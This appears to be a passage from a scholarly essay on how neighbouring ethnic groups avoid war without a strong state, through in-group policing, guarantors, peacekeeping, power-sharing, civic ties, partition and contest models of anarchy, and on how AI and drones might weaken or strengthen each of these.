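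The "active shield", one of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas, might suit the two communities. It is a weapon with built-in limits on its offensive use. A shield that fires only after an enemy attack is difficult to design, because it would have to detect who started the fighting, and either side might try to fool its sensors. A shield that stops working outside a certain area is easier to design, because it needs only its own location. If each bank's drones shut down over the river, both communities would have clearly defensive weapons, which Posen thought such groups lacked. Each community would still have to make sure that nobody had altered the software and that the other side had no unrestricted drones hidden away.

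## What keeps frightened groups from fighting

Most neighbouring groups never fight, even where the state is weak. In a 1996 article, Fearon and Laitin counted the outbreaks of ethnic violence in Africa from 1960 to 1979 and the opportunities neighbouring groups had to fight. They found about 20 outbreaks in roughly 38,000 opportunities, or about one in two thousand.

This figure makes the period sound calmer than it was. At that rate, a country with 60 pairs of neighbouring groups would still have an outbreak about every 33 years, and the records must have missed many small clashes. Nearly all of these countries also had some central authority, but few could send police to most villages, so other restraints must have helped keep the peace.

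### Reprisals and in-group policing

Fearon and Laitin explain this with a model in which people meet at random to trade or share a well, and each can cheat the other. Members of a group learn through gossip which of their own have cheated. Outsiders can see which group a person belongs to, but they can't tell its members apart or know how any one of them has behaved.

Where the state is weak, two customs can deter people from cheating or attacking members of other groups. Under the first, a victim's whole group retaliates against the offender's whole group, and people behave because they fear starting a spiral of reprisals. Under the second, called in-group policing, a group punishes its own members who attack outsiders, and the victim's group doesn't retaliate because it expects this punishment. Fearon and Laitin found real examples of both.

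Fear of a spiral, in which one person's cheating leads two groups to stop dealing with each other, restrains people only where the groups deal with each other often. In-group policing, in which a group punishes its own members for cheating outsiders, can work even between groups that seldom meet. Suppose that cheating someone from the other group brings a gain of 4, that an honest deal is worth 1, and that people make one deal a day, a tenth of them with the other group. If the groups stop dealing with each other for 30 days, the cheat loses three deals, so he still comes out ahead. If his own group shuns him for 30 days instead, he loses 27 deals, which are worth more than he gained.

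In-group policing also copes better with accidents than fear of reprisals does. If a drunk from one village burns a haystack in the other, his elders can make him pay for it, and the market opens the next morning. Where peace depends on fear of reprisals, the same fire may close the market for a month. The Ottoman Empire relied on a form of in-group policing when it let Christian and Jewish communities run many of their own courts and held their leaders responsible for order.

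This restraint can fail because it depends on what a group's leaders want. Leaders who can fine members for robbing outsiders can also fine them for trading with outsiders. The gossip and discipline that let a group control its members are also part of the cohesion that Posen thought neighbours would fear. A community that polices itself well could probably also raise a militia quickly.

### When a group cannot find its own offenders

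In the example, a group has to catch only about 15 percent of its cheats to make cheating not worth the risk. Gossip can easily expose that many when the offence is stealing a goat. It is less useful when a teenager uses an AI agent to hack the other community's clinic from his bedroom, since even his family may not know.

When attacks are hard to attribute, a group also has more trouble proving that it is trying to punish its own offenders. Suppose an honest group finds and punishes nine in ten of its offenders, and a group that shelters them punishes none. An offence is then ten times as likely to go unpunished in the second group, so the victims learn a lot by waiting to see whether anyone is punished. If the honest group can find only two offenders in ten, an offence is only 1.25 times as likely to go unpunished in the second group. The victims then learn almost nothing by waiting, and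 the honest group gets little credit for searching. An outsider who wants two groups to fight can also stage an attack that neither can punish, because the attacker belongs to neither.

AI would therefore weaken in-group policing of attacks made through software, and perhaps of attacks by drones that nobody saw take off. The effect would be smaller where the offender has to turn up in person. Fear of a spiral would also deter fewer attacks, because it deters an attacker only if he expects the victims to blame his group.

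If a group can't punish attackers, it can still try to make their attacks fail. One way is to prove mathematically that software has a particular property, such as never crashing with a memory error. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Such proofs have usually taken experts a long time. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI models that can write proofs could greatly reduce that work.

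A proof about software covers only the property proved, so ruling out memory errors is no help against a stolen password. Users also have to install the verified version, and a provincial police station with old computers may never do so. But hardened software, like the window bars in Jervis's comparison, protects its owner without threatening anyone, which hardly any other defence in this subject does. Unlike tools that search for flaws, which attackers can also use, it gives an attacker nothing to exploit. If two frightened communities both installed it, each would be safer and no more dangerous to the other.

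### Outside guarantors

Groups that have already fought each other need more than this, because making peace usually requires them to disarm. Barbara Walter, a political scientist, examined 41 civil wars in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). Between 1940 and 1990, only 20 percent of civil wars ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. States can keep their armies after a peace treaty, but the sides in a civil war have to merge or dissolve theirs and live under one government, and whichever side disarms first can no longer defend itself against the other.

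This is the commitment problem in its most severe form. Walter's remedy is a third-party guarantee, an outsider's promise to uphold the settlement, by force if necessary. In the cases she studied, negotiations always succeeded when an outsider made this promise, whatever the two sides had been fighting about, and usually failed when no one did.

No outside guarantee is certain, but Powell's condition suggests that one doesn't have to be. Suppose rebels have an even chance of winning now but only a 10 percent chance once they disarm, a shift of 40 percentage points. If war would destroy a fifth of the revenue, any shift of more than 25 points leads to war. An outsider who might step in and restore the rebels' even chance reduces the expected shift. If the chance of that is 38 percent or more, the expected shift falls below 25 points, and the rebels can accept a settlement.

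An outside guarantee has to last. Lake and Rothchild warn that an intervention the parties expect to fade may be worse than none. If the guarantor leaves after two years, the rebels face the same shift in power after their fighters have gone home.

UN peacekeepers failed to prevent the genocide in Rwanda, in which at least half a million people died. A peace agreement in August 1993 had provided for a UN force, and about 2,500 peacekeepers were in the country when the genocide began in April 1994. Extremists murdered ten Belgian soldiers, Belgium withdrew the rest of its troops, and the Security Council cut the force to a few hundred.

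Only eight of Walter's wars ended in a successful settlement, so her "always" rests on few cases. Outsiders may also prefer to guarantee agreements that look likely to hold. Fearon observes that some civil wars have ended by negotiation without a guarantor, which suggests that one is not indispensable. Walter's argument is strongest where both sides must disarm completely and at about the same time.

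AI could make a guarantor better informed without making it more willing to act. Patell and Guest discuss tying hands, which means making it more damaging to yourself to break your own promise. They are unsure that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and voters may care just as little about a promise to a distant minority. Soldiers on the ground tie a government's hands more tightly, because it cannot easily ignore an attack on them. A guarantor that sends drones and sensors instead risks fewer lives, so it may step in more readily, but it can also leave without much embarrassment when things get difficult. Guarantees that rely on these machines are therefore probably less credible, even though they are easier to offer.

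### Peacekeepers and automated monitors

Peacekeepers are usually too few to defeat anyone, but Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) found that they reduced the risk of another war by more than half. Peace often breaks down where they serve, partly because the UN sends them to the hardest places, and Fortna's estimate allows for this.

Small, lightly armed missions with the parties' consent often did as well as larger ones. Fortna interviewed peacekeepers and former fighters, and concluded that much of the benefit comes from calming fears. Peacekeepers can confirm that the other side is in its barracks, and can deal with a shooting at a checkpoint before either side decides it was the start of an offensive. In the earlier examples, this would lower each group's estimate of the chance that the other will attack.

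Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied UN missions in African civil wars, including wars where the fighting had not stopped. In a 2013 article, they estimated that about 106 civilians would die in a typical month of such a war without UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000 troops. In a 2014 article, they found that 10,000 troops reduced battle deaths by roughly 70 percent, but that UN police and unarmed observers had no such effect.

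These averages include some dreadful failures. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took the town of Srebrenica from a small Dutch battalion that was supposed to protect it, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Missions also depend on governments that may tire of them. A UN force of more than 10,000 left Mali in 2023 after the government told it to go.

The finding about observers is important for AI because watching is the part of peacekeeping that machines do best. From 2014 to 2022, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe watched the front line in eastern Ukraine with patrols, cameras and drones. It recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone, but good records did not stop either side from violating the ceasefire.

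Researchers at Yale University have followed the war in Sudan with satellite images and heat sensors, and reported breaches of the 2023 ceasefires. When the Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher in October 2025, the researchers found signs of mass killing within days. People still do most of this analysis, though software helps them decide where to look. More automation would have produced these findings sooner, but nobody was ready to send troops in response.

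Monitoring is more useful to people who can act on it themselves. In Syria, the company Hala Systems combined reports from plane-spotters with sensors and software that predicted where an aircraft would strike, then warned the people living there. Hala estimated that the warnings cut casualties by 20 to 30 percent in heavily bombed areas. Monitoring should also help most after a ceasefire, in the situation Fortna describes, where both sides would rather keep the peace but each needs to know that the other is keeping it. AI would probably strengthen peacekeeping in that situation, and do much less where one side has decided to fight.

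Some mediators have used AI to find out what people want. In 2020, UN envoys held online discussions with about 500 people in Yemen and 1,000 in Libya, using software that grouped thousands of written answers as they arrived. The envoys learned what ordinary people thought, as well as what armed leaders claimed those people thought. Libya's main factions signed a ceasefire in October 2020, but the election planned for December 2021 never took place.

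Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to write statements that people who disagreed might all accept. In their 2024 article in *Science*, British participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The participants were arguing about questions such as the voting age, and none of them expected the others to attack them. Frightened groups would also want to know who had trained the model. For now, AI looks more useful as an assistant to a mediator both sides trust than as a substitute for one.

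### A share of power

A group with its own ministers and generals has less to fear from the government and more to lose by fighting it. Lake and Rothchild recommend power-sharing, regional autonomy, public demonstrations of respect, and elections that make politicians depend on votes from several groups. They treat respect as a security matter because groups often see an attack on their culture as a sign of worse to come. Rothchild later grew sceptical of power-sharing, and in 2005 he and Philip Roeder called it an "impediment to peace". Other critics argue that it hardens ethnic divisions and rewards people for taking up arms.

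The effect of power-sharing on civil war is hard to measure because governments don't share power at random. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, describes two possible biases. If governments share power only with groups that might otherwise rebel, the groups in power will be unusually dangerous, and power-sharing will look less effective at preventing war than it is. If governments exclude dangerous groups for fear of a coup, as Roessler argues they do, power-sharing will look more effective than it is.

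The first bias can be large. Suppose a dangerous group has a 20 percent chance of rebelling if the government excludes it and a 10 percent chance if it gets a share of power, while a harmless group has a 5 percent chance of rebelling when excluded. If the government shares power only with dangerous groups, the included groups will rebel twice as often as the excluded ones. Anyone who compared only those two rates would conclude that power-sharing doubles the risk of rebellion, when it actually halves the risk for the groups that receive it.

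Wucherpfennig models the government's choice. A group has a chance p of winning a war for control of the state, and a war would cost it c. The government can offer a share x of power, but the group may doubt that it will keep its word, so the offer is worth only Ωx, where Ω runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (completely credible). An excluded group fights if p is greater than c. A group that has been offered a share fights if p − c is greater than Ωx. Power-sharing therefore prevents a war only when

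c < p ≤ c + Ωx.

The table shows how the group responds when c is 10 percent of the value of holding power and the government offers a 40 percent share.

| Group's chance of winning (p) | If excluded | If the offer is fully credible (Ω = 1) | If the group largely disbelieves it (Ω = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Peace | Peace | Peace |
| 30% | War | Peace | War |
| 60% | War | War | War |

The government will exclude the weakest group because it can do so safely. It has reason to share power with the middle group. If a war's damage to the government equaled 20 percent of the value of holding power, the government could expect 50 percent of that value from fighting the middle group and 60 percent from sharing with it. But if fighting would also discourage other groups from making demands, and the government valued that effect at 15 percent, it would prefer war. The strongest group would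 accept only a larger share than the middle group's.

Wucherpfennig then built a statistical model on the same logic and applied it to ethnic groups around the world. The results confirmed that governments share power strategically, in anticipation of conflict. After accounting for this, Wucherpfennig found that power-sharing still reduced conflict on average. The study counts groups as sharing power only if they have influence in practice, which is sensible because governments often fail to carry out formal agreements. But the underlying game is deliberately simple and assumes that each side knows how strong the other is.

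Even a fully credible offer can fail if a group has two kinds of war to choose from. Morelli and Rohner (2010), in *Natural Resource Distribution and Multiple Forms of Civil War*, consider a minority that could fight either for the whole state or for the independence of its own region. Suppose the country earns 100 from oil, 80 of it in the minority's region. The minority has a 60 percent chance of winning a war of independence, which would cost it 3, so it wants at least 45 (60 percent of 80, minus 3). It has only a 30 percent chance of winning a war for the whole state, which would cost the majority 5. The majority would therefore rather fight that war than accept less than 65 (70 percent of 100, minus 5). Together the two sides want at least 110, so no division of the 100 satisfies both.

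Morelli and Rohner conclude that a group's share must reflect its strength if it is to prevent a war over the state, and its region's resources if it is to prevent a war of secession. Their evidence is consistent with this. A formula based only on population, which many people would consider fair, may prevent neither kind of war.

AI could make power-sharing more or less likely. If cheap drones raised a small group's chance of winning from 8 to 30 percent, a government that had ignored the group would have a reason to offer it a share of power. This is one of the few ways the spread of weapons could improve a minority's position without a war. But the offer works only if Ω is high, and AI may lower Ω. A minority's generals can protect it only while the president needs their soldiers, and AI could reduce that need. Software that let each partner check the budget and the army payroll could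 raise Ω a little, but it would not make up for the minority's loss of command over troops.

### Clubs, newspapers and rumours

Ashutosh Varshney's *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002) is about why some Indian cities have repeated riots between Hindus and Muslims while similar cities have almost none. Using newspaper reports from 1950 to 1995, Varshney and Steven Wilkinson found that eight cities with 18 percent of India's urban population had nearly half of the riot deaths. Villages, where most Indians lived, had fewer than 4 percent.

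Varshney compared three violent cities with three peaceful ones of roughly similar religious make-up. In peaceful Calicut, 83 percent of the people he surveyed said Hindus and Muslims often ate together, compared with 54 percent in Aligarh, which had many riots. About 90 percent of families in Calicut said their children played with children of the other religion, compared with 42 percent in Aligarh.

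He thinks that such friendships are enough in a village, but that a city needs organisations such as mixed trade unions, business associations, parties and reading clubs. Their members lose money or influence if riots break out, and they know whom to ring when a story starts to spread. In Calicut, journalists and politicians checked rumours and denied the false ones. In Aligarh, local newspapers in 1990 printed a false story that staff at the Muslim university's hospital were murdering Hindu patients. Organisations like Calicut's give people more to lose from fighting and keep false reports from raising the perceived risk of attack.

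Riots destroy friendships and mixed clubs, so civic ties may be as much a result of peace as a cause of it. Varshney answers this objection with the cities' histories, in which the ties formed before the violence began elsewhere, but six cities are too few to settle the question. Wilkinson, working from much the same data, argued instead in *Votes and Violence* (2004) that the police can stop almost any riot if the state government tells them to, and that governments give the order when they need Muslim votes. If he is right, civic ties matter less than who commands the police, and would give little protection in a province that has lost its police altogether.

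Organisations can also set up systems to control rumours. After fighting between farmers and herders killed more than a hundred people in Kenya's Tana Delta in 2012 and 2013, a Canadian charity, the Sentinel Project, set up a service called Una Hakika, Swahili for "are you sure?". Residents text in a rumour, local volunteers check whether it is true, and the service texts back the answer. After the mob killings in India, WhatsApp limited how many chats a user could forward any message to, true or false. After it tightened the limit in 2020, the number of heavily forwarded messages fell by 70 percent.

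AI could help Una Hakika sort incoming messages and notice when the same story appears in ten villages. It is more of a threat to WhatsApp's method, which relies on recognising copies, because someone with a language model can write a new message each time instead of forwarding one. AI is therefore likely to weaken rumour control that relies on counting messages. Checks by trusted neighbours who go and look for themselves should remain fairly effective, but the volunteers will have more rumours to check in the same amount of time.

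### Drawing a line between groups

Chaim Kaufmann thinks all of this comes too late once war has hardened people's loyalties. In *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996), he argued that nobody can talk communities out of their fear after massacres, and that while they live intermixed, each has its own people to rescue and enemies to drive out. His solution was to separate them into regions they can defend. Of 27 ethnic civil wars that had ended since 1944, he counted only eight settled by an agreement without partition.

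Separating groups is supposed to reduce the loss a group suffers if it waits and its neighbour attacks. But when the British divided India in 1947, about 15 million people fled or were driven out, perhaps a million died, and the two new states went to war within months. Critics also argue that a promise of separation gives extremists a reason to expel people, to improve their position before the borders are drawn.

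The statistical evidence on partition is mixed. Nicholas Sambanis found in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (2000) that it did not significantly reduce the risk of another war. Carter Johnson replied in *Partitioning to Peace* (2008) that many partitions had left large minorities behind, and that in the few cases where they hadn't, war did not resume for at least five years. Together, these findings suggest that separation prevents war only if it is nearly complete, which is also when it does the most harm to the people it moves. Saideman pointed out that militias in Baghdad used neighbourhoods they had cleared as bases for further attacks.

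AI makes separating groups less attractive as a way to keep them safe. A river or ridge that stops infantry won't stop drones or a cyberattack on the waterworks. Cameras and sensors would make it easier for a ceasefire commission to watch a boundary, but the same tools could sort people by name, face or phone records, which would help anyone planning to expel a minority.

### Order without a state

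Of these restraints, only in-group policing is much use if outsiders stay away and there is no government to share. Economists have asked whether such groups can settle into a stable balance. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as a situation in which people can seize and hold resources by force and no higher authority sets the rules. He argues that anarchy is "not chaos" and can last. His examples include the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim-jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals.

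Suppose two communities share a valley and divide their efforts between farming and fighting. If F₁ and F₂ are their fighting efforts, community 1 holds this share of the valley:

p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. The higher it is, the more land a community gains by doubling its militia. Hirshleifer finds that anarchy can last only if m is low enough for extra fighting effort to bring strongly diminishing returns, and if both sides' incomes stay above what they need to survive.

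If two equal communities have farm output proportional to their effort, each puts a share m/(2 − m) of its effort into fighting. Suppose the valley is worth 100 and each community needs 30 to survive. If m is 1/2, each puts a third of its effort into fighting and lives on two-thirds of its half of the valley, or 33, which leaves it poor but stable. If better weapons raise m to 2/3, each puts half its effort into fighting and is left with 25, which is too little to survive on, even though neither has become more aggressive or gained any land.

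A high m also makes small advantages grow, because conquered land supports more fighters. In the long run, the ratio of the communities' land equals the ratio of the shares of resources they devote to fighting, raised to the power m/(1 − m). If one community's share is 10 percent larger than the other's, it ends up with 10 percent more land when m is 1/2, and about 2.4 times as much when m is 0.9. At m = 1 no division is stable, so one side takes everything and anarchy gives way to hierarchy. Anarchy can also dissolve into what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everyone takes what they can while on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

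*Order Without Law?* later disputed one of Hirshleifer's examples, the California gold rush, which economists had often cited as proof that people can create secure property rights without a state. The paper shows that the miners' codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers as with those of claim holders, and that the result was chronic insecurity and litigation.

Other criticisms concern the model. *War or peace?* (2006) objects to analyses that give everyone in anarchy the same preferences, and argues, following Hobbes, that moderates who want cooperation usually live alongside "dominators" who don't. The model also has communities adjust their efforts gradually, so it leaves out what frightened groups worry about most, a surprise attack that wipes them out overnight. Even when the model is stable, its communities remain in an armed standoff.

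Nobody knows whether AI would raise or lower m, and therefore whether it would make such a standoff more or less stable. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses a related model in which victory depends on the difference between the two sides' resources. It identifies advances in weaponry as an important driver of conflict and, less often, of its resolution. If drones make massed attacks fail, as they often have in Ukraine, m should fall, and a valley with drones could be calmer than one without. If better software lets one side find and destroy everything the other owns, m should rise.

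The economist Peter Leeson is more optimistic about what people can do without a government. *Pirates, prisoners, and preliterates* (Leeson 2013) examines how Caribbean pirates, drug gangs, prison inmates and tribes have enforced rules privately. The basic method is to stop dealing with anyone who cheats, and each of these societies developed institutions to strengthen it.

Leeson's best-known case is Somalia. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), he compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of Siad Barre's government with the same measures from 2000 to 2005, when the country had no effective central government. Fourteen had improved. Life expectancy had risen from 46 to more than 48 years, and infant mortality had fallen by about a quarter. School enrolment and adult literacy had declined.

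Somali customary law, which Leeson credits with much of the order that remained, is a working example of in-group policing. Every man belongs to a group of relatives who must jointly pay compensation for his offences, traditionally 100 camels for killing a man. His relatives therefore have a strong reason to keep him out of trouble, and the victim's relatives have someone to negotiate with besides the killer. AI would weaken this system, like any other in-group policing, by making offenders harder to identify, because nobody can claim compensation until they know which group the offender belongs to.

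Leeson's comparison has serious problems. It starts from one of Africa's worst governments, while it was bombing its own cities, and leaves out the war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed hundreds of thousands of people. Some of the improvement came from money Somalis abroad sent home, and from medicines that were saving children in neighbouring countries too. So the figures show that having no government can be better than having a murderous one, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

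Somaliland, in the northwest, had the same customary law as the south but was much more peaceful for most of this period. Its elders used that law to end fighting between clans in the early 1990s. At a conference in Borama in 1993, they set up a government with a president, a parliament and a police force.
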